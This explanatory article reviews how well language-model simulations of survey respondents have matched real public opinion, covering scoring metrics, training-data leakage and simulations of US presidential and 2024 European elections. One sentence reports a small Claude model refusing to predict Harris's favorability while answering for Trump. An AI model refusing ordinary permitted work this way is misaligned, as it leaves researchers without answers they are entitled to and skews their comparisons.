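# How accurately language model simulations have predicted real public opinion

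## How simulated polls are made and scored

A simulated poll is an estimate of public opinion made without interviewing anyone. A large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, answers survey questions in the role of one described person after another, and a researcher adds up the answers as a pollster would. Each imagined person is called a simulated respondent, and a set of them treated as a survey sample is called a synthetic sample. Academics often call it a "silicon sample", a term from a 2023 study of American voters by Lisa Argyle and colleagues.

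Simulated polls are attractive because they are cheaper and faster than surveying people. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a study from Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people. Several companies now sell simulated answers instead. In spring 2026, the news site Axios covered a survey whose respondents were software agents built by a company named Aaru, as FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) pointed out. The survey reported that 88 percent of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem.

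FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, refuses to count simulated polls. Since June 2026, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has reserved the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human beings. Under that rule, "simulated poll" is a contradiction in terms, so it helps to read the phrase as "a prediction of what a poll would find". Anyone can check such a prediction once the real result is in, but how much a good score is worth depends on how the researchers made the prediction and what they compared it with.

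### From personas to percentages

The first job is to assemble a cast that looks like the population. A persona is the description that goes to the model, usually age, sex, race, education, place and party. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, took his from life: he wrote one for each of 1,500 adults who had answered a real Verasight survey in June 2025, so that he could set the simulated answers beside the real ones. The model then receives the persona, a question and the permitted answers. A shortened prompt in the same style would be:

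> Answer as this person would, choosing one of the listed answers. You are a 61-year-old white woman with a bachelor's degree, living in Florida. You are a moderate and an independent. Do you approve or disapprove of how Donald Trump is doing as president? Strongly approve / somewhat approve / somewhat disapprove / strongly disapprove / don't know.

Run this 1,500 times with a new persona each time and the result is a column of answers that looks just like survey data.

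Then comes weighting. If women make up 51 percent of adults but only 48 percent of the synthetic sample, each woman's answer counts 51/48 times, or about 1.06. Pollsters do this for several traits at once, adjusting in rounds until all the totals match the census (the trade's word is raking). The estimated share of the population giving answer *r* is a weighted average:

share(*r*) = Σ *wᵢ pᵢ*(*r*) / Σ *wᵢ*

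Here *wᵢ* is the weight of simulated respondent *i*, and *pᵢ*(*r*) is the probability that this respondent gives answer *r*. If the model picks a single answer, *pᵢ*(*r*) is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. The topline is the share of the whole population giving each answer.

Morris and his colleagues later built a more elaborate pipeline, codenamed THESEUS, that does not need survey respondents to copy. It draws 1,000 adult citizens from the records of the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Those records contain nothing about politics, so statistical models fitted to about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of personal finances and source of news. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then returns a probability for every answer to 16 questions, and raking follows. The predicted attitudes missed the real distributions by about 3.6 points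 on average before the language model was involved, and the finished poll missed by 6.6 points. The prompt also told the model that "don't know" should get 18 to 35 percent on obscure policy questions, so any accuracy on those shares comes partly from a human's estimate.

A researcher can ask a model the survey questions one at a time or all at once. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) timed both methods using GPT-5.4 and a questionnaire from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Each simulated respondent took about 20 seconds when the questions were asked one at a time and 3 seconds when they were asked together. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model answering questions separately has no access to its earlier answers, so the same simulated person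 is more likely to contradict herself.

There are also several ways to get probabilities out of a model, and they give different results. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word before writing it, so a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" directly. These are usually concentrated on one or two answers far more than real opinion is, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes. The researcher can instead have the model write out thirty draws in a row (such as ABBBAAB...) or state percentages. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tried all three methods on a biased coin, and both the written draws and the stated percentages came much closer to the coin's true odds than the probabilities read off directly.

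### Personas, twins and direct questions

Morris's 2025 experiment used demographic personas, the most common variant. Researchers build a digital twin, a more ambitious variant, from one real person's earlier answers or interview, and judge it by whether it gives that person's answers to new questions. Companies use the term loosely. The "digital twins" in the title of the Verasight study, for example, are census records with statistically likely politics attached, so they don't represent particular people.

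The remaining variant asks the model about a whole group instead of simulating individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini what percentage of a group, such as conservative white women, would choose each answer. They compared this with the persona method on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, for 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology. Asking about the group came closer to the real distribution in 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group.

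Most of the difference was in the spread of answers. When the researchers had the model play the same persona twenty times, it often chose the same option every time, so a divided group appeared unanimous. This is an extreme form of variance compression, in which simulated answers vary less than real ones. The persona method sometimes did better when the real group was close to unanimous. Unlike a table of percentages, it also allows follow-up questions.

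### Measuring the miss

Two questions from Morris's first study show how the scoring works. The simulated figures come from GPT-4o-mini, which performed best of the OpenAI models he tried.

| Question | Answer | Real poll (%) | Simulated (%) | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's job performance | Approve | 42 | 39 | −3 |
| | Disapprove | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| | Don't know | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Local zoning rules | Limit them to build more homes | 28 | 59 | +31 |
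| | Keep them unchanged | 43 | 41 | −2 |
| | Don't know | 29 | 0 | −29 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. For Trump's approval it is (3 + 5 + 3) / 3, or 3.7 points, and for zoning it is 20.7 points. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count more. It is 3.8 points for approval and 24.5 for zoning. The simulation also put the wrong side ahead on zoning.

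Bias is the average miss with its direction kept, so misses in opposite directions cancel. It means little within a single question, because the real and simulated percentages each add up to about 100 and the misses cancel out. It is useful when the same quantity appears in many polls. For example, Trump's net approval was −13 in the real poll and −21 in the simulated one, which is 8 points too low. If the next ten simulated polls were also 8 points too low, that would be bias. If half of them were 8 points too high, the bias would be near zero but the mean absolute error would still be 8. In this example, the miss on the lead is also bigger than the miss on either share, so errors on leads and errors on shares aren't comparable.

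Merging answer categories can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Morris's model underestimated "strongly disapprove" by 4 points and overestimated "somewhat disapprove" by 8, but these errors partly cancel, so the merged row in the table shows an error of only 5 points after rounding. Gong and colleagues therefore used the earth-mover's distance, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to shift along the scale to match the real ones. Under this measure, confusing approval with disapproval counts as a much larger error than confusing "strongly" with "somewhat".

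A fairly accurate overall result can also hide large errors in subgroups, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. In the real poll, 70 percent of Black adults disapproved of Trump, compared with 85 percent in the simulation. Subgroup error is calculated the same way as overall error, but for one part of the population, and it often reveals stereotyping. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that people's politics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in simulated answers.

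### Two meanings of calibration

A simulated poll can be calibrated in two senses. In the first, its shares match the real ones, so if 42 percent of real respondents approve, the simulation also gives 42 percent. In the second, the probabilities the model assigns to personas match how often the real people behind them approve. Among all the personas given a 65 percent chance of approving, for example, about 65 percent of the real people should approve.

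A simulation can match the overall split in public opinion and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose 42 percent of the public approves, and a model picks 42 percent of the personas at random, predicts that they will certainly approve, and predicts that the rest certainly won't. The overall share is correct, but the model is wrong about 49 percent of individuals. Forecasters measure this kind of error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The random model scores 0.49. A model that gives everyone a 42 percent chance of approving scores 0.24, even though it doesn't distinguish between individuals.

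A good Brier score proves little by itself. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares a model's probabilities for each person with the answer frequencies of other respondents, which require no information about the person, and with an ordinary regression on the same profile.

### What counts as out of sample

A model can repeat a poll result that was in its training data. The training cutoff is the date on which that data ends. Temporal leakage occurs when the result, or news of it, reaches the model or its designers before they fix the prediction. A backtest uses a result that was already public when developers trained the model or researchers chose the method. The study by Gong and colleagues is a backtest. The survey data came out in March 2023, the model's cutoff was October 2023, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the training text may have included summaries of the survey.

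Even slight leakage distorts a test of a model's accuracy. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as shifting the leak-free forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome. This leaves (1 − *w*) of the original error and (1 − *w*)² of the squared error. Leakage therefore removes 51 percent of the squared error at *w* = 0.3 and 75 percent at *w* = 0.5. The model need not have seen the result itself, since a few weeks of later news coverage might be enough.

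The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this cannot settle whether leakage occurred. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, because a model has fresher knowledge of the months near its cutoff.

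Researchers use "out of sample" for three kinds of test that differ in strength. The weakest requires only that the result came after the model's training cutoff. Stated cutoffs are uncertain. For GPT-4o-mini, Morris gives September 2024 and Gong and colleagues give October 2023. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend adding a buffer of a few months or using the model's release date as the limit. They also show that web search can return later information even when restricted by date. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page celebrating a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

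Real answers can also influence a simulation through its designers' choices. Morris and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning in the prompt cut the error of THESEUS from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, which they could know only by checking against real answers. Because they had seen those answers, even though the model had not, the final figure probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly.

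In a prospective test, researchers record the predictions before the real result exists, so the model cannot have seen it. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but researchers must wait for the result before they can score the predictions. Elections also follow months of published polls, so a model that has read those polls, or can search for them, may just be repeating them.

Questions that have never been polled are therefore useful tests, because the model has no earlier poll to copy. The zoning question was close to this kind, and the simulation's error on it was 20.7 points, as the table shows. It was not a prospective test, because the human answers had already been collected when Morris ran the simulation. The most demanding design asks the model new questions and records its predictions before anyone polls the public.

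### The margin of error and the fair comparison

A real poll's margin of error is the range within which the true answer likely falls, according to Kennedy and Atske (2026) in *How precise are polls really?*. Calculating it depends on random selection, as in a probability sample, where everyone on the list the pollster draws from has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pollsters usually get such a sample by picking home addresses at random from a list of all those in the country and writing to them by post, according to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* Chance alone then determines how far the sample's result is from the truth, and 95 percent of such samples land within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of it, where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. For an even split and 1,000 people, that is 3.1 points.

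A company can enter 50,000 simulated respondents into the margin-of-error formula and report a margin of 0.4 points. That margin describes how much the result would vary if the same model answered the same prompts again, not how far the model is from the public. Morris and colleagues raised the number of simulated respondents in THESEUS from 500 to 5,000, which would shrink the computed margin from 4.4 points to 1.4, but the actual error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Rothschild and colleagues avoid the phrase "synthetic sample" because no sampling has taken place.

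A simulation's accuracy can also be expressed as the number of real respondents needed to match it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) looks for the number of simulated answers beyond which the confidence interval becomes too narrow to contain the true value. A rougher estimate uses squared error. On an evenly split question, a random sample of 100 people has a typical error of √(0.25/100), or 5 points, so a simulation that typically misses by 5 points is about as accurate as a poll of 100 people, however many personas it uses. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) stresses that different models share errors, which limits the benefit of averaging them.

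Zero error would be an unfair standard for simulated polls, since real polls miss too. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23 percent missed the lead by more than their theoretical margin of error, rather than the expected 5 percent, because the formula ignores people who refuse to answer, late deciders and wrong guesses about who will vote. Morris and colleagues instead measure THESEUS against a "sampling floor". They drew 100 random samples of 1,000 from their real interviews and recorded how far these strayed from the full set. This is a strict comparison, because a second poll by another firm, with different methods and kinds of refusal, would normally miss by more than the floor.

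The other comparison is with a baseline, a simple forecast that a simulation must beat to add any information. For predicting individuals' answers, Chen and colleagues used a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, along with standard statistical models. None of the four language models beat the best of these baselines. On American attitudes they at most tied the lookup table, and on the World Values Survey they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. For a topline, the natural baseline is the last published poll, and for an election it may be the polling average or the previous result in the same place.

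## American presidential elections, from reproducing 2012–2020 to predicting 2024

The first tests of simulated polling tried to reproduce how people had voted in past elections. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023, gave the silicon sample its name. It used data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters that runs around every presidential election. For each respondent, the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory giving the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party and interest in politics, and saying whether they went to church and discussed politics with family and friends. The 2012 and 2016 backstories also included the person's state and how the American flag made them feel. The researchers then had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, complete a sentence such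 as "In 2016, I voted for...". They looked at the probability the model gave each candidate's name and counted a Republican vote whenever the Republican's probability was above 50 percent.

| Election | Inside GPT-3's training text? | Republican share among respondents (%) | Republican share from GPT-3 (%) | Miss (points) | Simulated vote matches the real person's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yes | 40.4 | 39.1 | −1.3 | 85 |
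| 2016 | Yes | 47.7 | 43.2 | −4.5 | 87 |
| 2020 | No | 41.2 | 47.2 | +6.0 | 89 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so only the 2020 election falls outside it. The model's agreement with individual respondents kept rising that year, which Argyle and colleagues took as a sign that the method might work beyond the training data. But its estimate of the overall vote share got worse, missing by 6 points. An 11 percent error rate among individuals can produce an error that large if most of the mistakes run in the same direction. Reusing the 47.7 percent from the 2016 survey would have given an error of 6.5 points, only half a point larger.

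(GPT-3's 47.2 percent happens to be very close to Trump's actual share of the two-party vote in 2020, which was 47.7 percent. That is luck. The personas described the people in the survey, who leaned further towards Biden than the country did, so 41.2 was the number to hit.)

Individual agreement was high because the backstory included the person's party. The simulated vote matched the real one for 97 percent of strong partisans in all three years, but for only 59, 62 and 53 percent of pure independents, where random guessing would match 50 percent. When the researchers removed parts of the backstory in the 2016 test, GPT-3 could predict votes from either party affiliation or ideology, but party affiliation worked better. The study did not test the natural baseline, a rule that predicts every Democrat will vote for the Democratic candidate and every Republican for the Republican. The 2020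 respondents also stated their party in 2020, so the personas gave the model some information from after its training cutoff.

### Close averages, wrong spread

In 2023 a team of political scientists used the same survey for a harder test. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and asked how warmly each person felt, from 0 to 100, towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. They ran every profile 30 times, producing about 3.6 million ratings.

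Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, although that is a loose standard when people's ratings vary as widely as these do. The simulated ratings varied much too little. The gap between how people rate their own party and how they rate the other one had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among real partisans and 16.1 among simulated ones. The simulated gap was also wider on average, so the simulated public was more hostile than the real one.

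This matters to anyone who uses a simulation to plan a real survey. Based on the simulated data, a researcher would need to interview only 33 partisans to have a 99 percent chance of detecting a rise in hostility since 2012, which is almost ten times too few. The simulated relationships between traits and feelings were also unreliable. When the team ran the same regressions on real and simulated answers, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

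A prompt with only the political facts (ideology, party, registration, interest in politics) did about as well as the full persona, while a prompt with only the demographic facts did far worse on politically charged groups. That fits the GPT-3 results, where party accounted for most of the predictive accuracy. The team also ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers differed slightly from April's. OpenAI updated the model on June 25 without changing the product's name, and in July the coldest ratings were noticeably warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler.

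### Simulating 2020 with models that had read about it

Later models had the 2020 result in their training text, so their scores on that election are hard to interpret. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the most elaborate simulation, *ElectionSim*. They collected 171 million tweets from 2020, kept about a million users who had posted often enough, and trained classifiers to label each one by gender, age, race, ideology and party. For each state, they drew users from this pool to match the electorate in census and ANES data. The model received each user's labels and a sample of their posts, and answered survey questions as that user.

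The best run used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and about 300,000 simulated voters. It picked the right 2020 winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.) and in 12 of 15 battlegrounds. Repeating the 2016 results would have gotten 46 of 51 right, because five states changed hands between the two elections. The model's training data also included information about the 2020 election. The run's vote share estimates were typically off by 7 points.

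The accuracy depended on matching the sampled users to each state, however. When the researchers instead drew users at random from the pool, they got 26 of 51 right, the same score as predicting a Biden win in every state.

Asking a model to forecast state results directly, without simulating voters, takes much less computation and gets far closer to the 2020 result. In *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) told a model to act as an election predictor and asked what percentage a candidate would win in a given state, as a whole number. They treated the probabilities the model assigned to each number as its forecast. For 2020, the average error was 0.45 points for Biden and 0.44 for Trump. No pollster gets within half a point in the average state, so the model was probably recalling the result.

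### The 2020 map as a forecast for 2024

The 2024 presidential election was the first that researchers could simulate with modern chat models before the result was known. A simple baseline is to assume that every state votes as it did in 2020. This would have been right in 45 of 51 contests but wrong about the president, because six states (Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) switched from the Democrats to Trump. To improve on this baseline, a simulation has to predict some of those six changes or estimate vote shares more accurately.

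In a paper dated November 4, 2024, the day before the vote, Bradshaw and colleagues applied the method that had reproduced the 2020 result so well. They predicted that Kamala Harris would win by 303 electoral votes to 235, with a 95 percent chance of victory. Trump won by 312 to 226. The predicted total suggests that the method repeated the 2020 result, because the states Biden won that year are worth exactly 303 electoral votes under the allocation based on the 2020 census.

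The 95 percent figure comes from a separate mistake. The researchers calculated the national forecast by multiplying the state probabilities together as if the states were independent. But if a forecast overrates the Democrat in Pennsylvania, it has probably overrated her in Michigan and Wisconsin too, for the same reason. Treating the states as independent makes these errors cancel out in the calculation, so the national forecast looks far more certain than it should.

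They also simulated hypothetical contests between five Republicans and five Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The model favored the Democrats in almost all of them. The exception was Trump in 2016, whose actual victory would have been in the model's training data.

### The multi-step simulation

*A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed simulation of the 2024 election, which went through three versions. In the simplest, the model received a persona made from census-style traits (age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, household size, children, education, occupation, personal and family income, and place) and chose the Democrat, the Republican or no preference. The second version added the parties' agendas and the candidates' biographies, which the researchers took from Ballotpedia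 and had another model summarize.

The third version had two steps. The model first placed the persona on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, given the persona's traits and the parties' positions. The researchers then added that label to the persona and asked the model for its vote. These personas don't include party membership, so the model has to infer the political leanings that GPT-3 was given.

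The pool held more than 330,000 personas, with at least 4,269 in each state. Yu and colleagues averaged the errors in Trump's predicted share of the two-party vote across 11 competitive states, weighting each state by its electoral votes. The last row below shows the same calculation for the official 2020 results, treated as a forecast for 2024.

| Forecast for 2024, 11 competitive states | Average miss (points) | Bias (points) |
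|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, traits only | 21.4 | 21.4 towards Harris |
| GPT-4o, traits and campaign information | 26.0 | 26.0 towards Harris |
| GPT-4o, multi-step | 3.5 | 3.0 towards Harris |
| Llama 3.1 70B, multi-step | 6.9 | 5.4 towards Harris |
| Qwen 72B, multi-step | 10.7 | 9.5 towards Harris |
| DeepSeek-V3, multi-step | 14.6 | 14.6 towards Harris |
| ElectionSim | 4.7 | 1.3 towards Trump |
| Every state votes as in 2020 | 2.8 | 2.8 towards Harris |

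Asking for ideology first cut GPT-4o's error from 26 points to 3.5, though it was still less accurate than the simulations of the 2020 election. The other three models did much worse with identical prompts, so the method did not carry over to them.

The individual states show where the simulation added something. The figures are Trump's percentage of the two-party vote.

| State | GPT-4o, multi-step | 2020 result | 2024 result |
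|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 51.1 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Florida | 53.6 | 51.7 | 56.6 |
| Georgia | 44.4 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| Michigan | 48.9 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| Minnesota | 43.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Nevada | 34.8 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| New Hampshire | 49.5 | 46.3 | 48.6 |
| North Carolina | about 46 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 47.9 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Texas | 56.4 | 52.8 | 56.9 |
| Wisconsin | 54.9 | 49.7 | 50.4 |

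(The North Carolina figure follows from the other ten and the average miss.)

The simulation came closer than the 2020 result to the 2024 outcome in five of the 11 states. In Texas, it predicted that Trump would gain 3.6 points, and he gained 4.1. The 2020 result was closer in the other six states, including Nevada, where the simulation was off by 17 points. The simulation picked the right winner in 6 of the 11 states, compared with 5 for the 2020 map, because it correctly moved Arizona and Wisconsin to Trump but wrongly moved North Carolina to Harris.

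*GA-S³* (2025), a later paper on simulating social networks, scored the same forecast on 15 battleground states and also found five misses. Outside the battlegrounds, the simulation had Harris narrowly ahead in Alaska, which Trump won easily. It therefore got at least six states wrong, the same number as the 2020 map. If the remaining states voted as they had in 2020, Harris would have won the simulated election with 301 electoral votes to 237.

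The simulations were less accurate for subgroups than for overall results. Yu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's simulation of 2020 against a Pew Research Center study of how different groups voted. Simulated men favored the Republican side by 47.6 points, compared with 2 points among real men. The simulation also exaggerated differences by race, age and education. Ideology predicted the simulated vote too well, accounting for 75 percent of the variation in the 2024 simulation by a standard rough measure, against 44 percent among real ANES respondents. With the other three models, ideology predicted the vote so closely that the regression broke down. One would expect this from a method that has the model predict a persona's ideology and then use that prediction to choose its vote.

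### Was it a forecast?

Yu and colleagues posted their paper in December 2024, after the vote. They write that they ran the multi-step version for all 50 states before the election, and *GA-S³* lists their work among the predictions that came before the results. An earlier paper by much of the same team, *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning* (Yu, Weng and colleagues, 2024), was listed in November 2024. Its April 2025 revision reports detailed results for 2016 and 2020 but gives no state figures for 2024. The earlier paper therefore doesn't show that anyone outside the team could have read the forecast before election day.

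The December paper is also too vague about the models' training cutoffs, saying only that the training text predated 2024. That is right for GPT-4o, whose cutoff Bradshaw and colleagues give as October 2023, and for Llama 3.1, for which Meta gives December 2023. But DeepSeek-V3 came out in late December 2024, seven weeks after the vote, so at least its results cannot be a forecast. It was also the least accurate of the multi-step runs, so there is no sign that its training data included the result. The GPT-4o figures are best described as a test on an election held after the model's training cutoff, run by researchers who say they had not seen the result.

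ElectionSim has a better claim to being a forecast, since its paper appeared in October 2024, before the election. Its average miss of 4.7 points was larger than that of the 2020 results, and it was the only simulation in the comparison to lean towards Trump. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2024 election again with the ElectionSim framework. It reported 46 of 51 contests right, including 11 of 15 battlegrounds, with an average miss of 3.1 points and a bias of 2.3 points towards Harris. That is one more contest right than on the 2020 map, and two more in the battlegrounds. But this was a backtest, and by then almost any new model's training text would include the result, so it is odd that the score was not higher. The paper also tested "decision models", which pick from a list of options without writing any text. These still got most state winners right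 at much lower cost, but their vote shares were further off than those of ordinary language models.

### What the models answered during the campaign

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put election questions to about a dozen models almost every day of the campaign and stored each answer with its date, so the timing of the predictions doesn't have to be taken on trust. The questions included how each state would vote and what share of the popular vote each candidate would win.

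*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses one part of this archive, in which models without personas predicted what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favorable opinion of Harris or of Trump. It compares the answers from nine model set-ups with five national polls from July to October by Ipsos, ABC News, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN.

All nine models overestimated Harris's favorability. The median model put it at about 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80 percent when the polls showed opinion close to evenly split. The errors for Trump were smaller, mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll used. Averaging the answers over seven days to match each poll's dates did not remove the tilt toward Harris. The models were predicting November's exit poll, while the benchmarks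 were polls from earlier in the campaign. That mismatch could explain a few points of error, but not the roughly 30-point errors of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

The models' answers also didn't change over time as public opinion does. Many models gave identical figures for days at a time, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout. Set-ups with web search changed their answers more often but didn't become consistently more accurate. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had plenty of information about Trump from his decade in the news, whereas Harris became the nominee only in summer 2024, after several of the models' training cutoffs.

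Some models refused to answer. One small Claude model predicted Trump's numbers but declined to predict Harris's. Parikh and colleagues point out that the models left in the comparison may be the ones most likely to give a confident number, and that those could be the worst calibrated.

Any of the five polls would have been much closer to the other four than GPT-4o was. The same model came within 3.5 points of the vote when Yu and colleagues prompted it to consider ideology first. The two tasks differ, but with errors ranging from about 3 to 26 points, researchers need to choose their method before they see the result.

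### How the answer gets in, and how to tell

An election's result can reach a simulation through the training text, a later version of the model, web search, or the people who design the test, and each route leaves different evidence.

The best-known way for election results to leak into a simulation is through the model's training text, and Yu and colleagues' earlier paper contains a clear sign of this. When the personas included traits but not ideology, GPT-4o gave Trump 63 percent of the vote among the 2016 ANES respondents and 30 percent among the 2020 respondents, compared with real figures of 47.7 and 41.2. Trump's share fell 33 points in the simulation and 6.5 points in the real sample, and the simulation's error favoured the winner both times. Adding campaign information made the swing larger, from 66 percent to 10. The prompt stated the year, and Yu and colleagues noticed that the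 predictions drifted towards that year's winner.

Bradshaw and colleagues' experiment can test whether a model is recalling an election result, although they did not design it for that. If a model asked for the result without personas comes within half a point of the actual result in most states, its good score on that election may come from memory. Their imaginary contests are a second check, because a model that favors one party in every match-up except the one that really happened is probably recalling that result.

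Removing the date from the prompt is a less informative test for leakage, because a question about Biden and Trump identifies the election fairly well without it. A flat result therefore doesn't show whether leakage occurred. When Zhang and colleagues removed the date, accuracy on vote-related questions went from 80.3 to 80.7 percent, and they suspected that removing it had made it easier for the model to draw on what it knew of the outcome.

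A model doesn't always reproduce an election result that was in its training text. GPT-4o's training text covered the 2020 election, yet its traits-only simulation of that election missed by 23 points across 21 states, about as much as the same version missed the 2024 result. A model given the role of a 40-year-old nurse in Ohio evidently doesn't always draw on the Ohio result. Testing a method on past elections can therefore overstate its accuracy, but it doesn't always, so no single correction applies to every such test.

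Model updates are a less obvious problem. Companies revise models without changing their names, as the ChatGPT answers from the summer of 2023 showed, and a revision can add newer training text. A researcher who reruns a 2024 forecast in 2026 under the same product name may therefore be using a model trained on text that reports the result. Researchers can guard against this by recording the exact dated version, as Zhang and colleagues did for the GPT-4o model that labeled their Twitter users, and by keeping the raw answers. Open models are safer because nobody else can change a copy stored on the researcher's own machines.

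Web search could not have leaked the winner to Parikh and colleagues' simulations, because their data were collected before the election was decided. Search could still have supplied polls, so a simulation that uses it has to beat the polling average. When a past election is simulated, search has to be off entirely because date filters work so badly.

Known results can influence a simulation through its designers' choices, and this is the hardest channel to check because no test of the model can detect what the researchers knew. Yu and colleagues built three versions and adopted the third because it matched known results best. As with THESEUS, this makes the score on those results optimistic. The third version's bias was 0.3 points for 2020 and 3.0 points towards Harris for 2024. ElectionSim's 47 of 51 likewise comes from the best of several combinations of model and method, which the team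 then ran again with a larger sample.

A forecast published before the vote cannot have used the result. Among the 2024 simulations, Bradshaw and colleagues' paper is the clearest case, with a full national forecast and a pre-election date on its first page. It gave Kamala Harris, who lost, a 95 percent chance of winning.

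## The 2024 European Parliament election and the 2026 Makerfield by-election

Forecasting an American presidential vote mostly means working out which of two parties a person leans towards. Elections in most democracies are harder to forecast because more parties compete. A center-left German might vote for the Social Democrats, the Greens or a smaller party, or stay at home, so a simulation can place her correctly on the left–right scale and still get her vote wrong. Two groups of researchers have tried simulated polls on multi-party elections before the result was known, the first across the whole European Union in June 2024 and the second in one English constituency in June 2026.

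### Twenty-seven countries at once

The European Parliament election consists of 27 national elections, each with its own parties. In *United in Diversity*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo how individual people in all 27 countries would vote and compared the totals with the official results.

Each persona described a real person, one of 26,047 eligible voters interviewed in May and June 2023 for Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The prompt named the person's country and the parties competing there, then gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, social class and type of place (city or countryside). It also gave their interest in politics, position on the left–right scale, opinion on whether the EU should take more decisions, and trust in the EU. One persona was a 28-year-old upper-middle-class woman with a degree who lived in a big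 German city, was center-left and trusted the EU. The model had to predict whether she would vote and for which party, answering in as few words as possible. The prompt didn't include party membership, which had contributed most to the predictions in the GPT-3 study of American voters.

The researchers collected GPT-4 Turbo's answers before the election, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024), a university news item published three days after the vote. The model's training text ended in 2023, so it could not have included the result. The researchers weighted the answers and added them up by country.

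*United in Diversity* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which presents the results more fully, reports that the simulation predicted an average turnout of 83 percent, while the real average was 49 percent. Turnout across the EU as a whole was just under 51 percent in both 2019 and 2024, so repeating the 2019 figure would have predicted the 2024 figure almost exactly.

This error affects the party shares too. If 83 percent of the simulated public votes but only 49 percent of the real public does, at least 34 of every 83 simulated voters, or about two in five, correspond to people who stayed at home. Pollsters also interview many people who won't vote, so they use statistical models to estimate who is likely to turn out. Von der Heyde and colleagues suggest that simulations may need the same step.

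The simulation predicted the winning party correctly in 11 of the 27 countries. On average, it ranked only 8 percent of a country's parties in the correct position, and in at least half the countries it ranked none correctly. Its estimates of a party's share were off by an average of 7 to 15 percentage points.

An average miss of 7 points per party is a much worse result in a multi-party system than in a two-party contest, because most of the parties are small. Suppose eight parties win 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives each of them 12.5 percent will miss by 17.5 points on the largest party, 7.5 on the second, 2.5 on each of the next three and 7.5 on each of the last three. The average miss is 6.9 points, so a simulation that missed by an average of 7 would do no better than an even split.

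Some of the error probably comes from the question format, in which GPT-4 Turbo returned one party per persona. If 40 percent of one group of center-left voters backs the Social Democrats and 35 percent backs the Greens, a model that always names the most likely party assigns the whole group to the Social Democrats. This is another case of variance compression, which distorts results more with eight parties than with two.

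### Who the simulation got wrong

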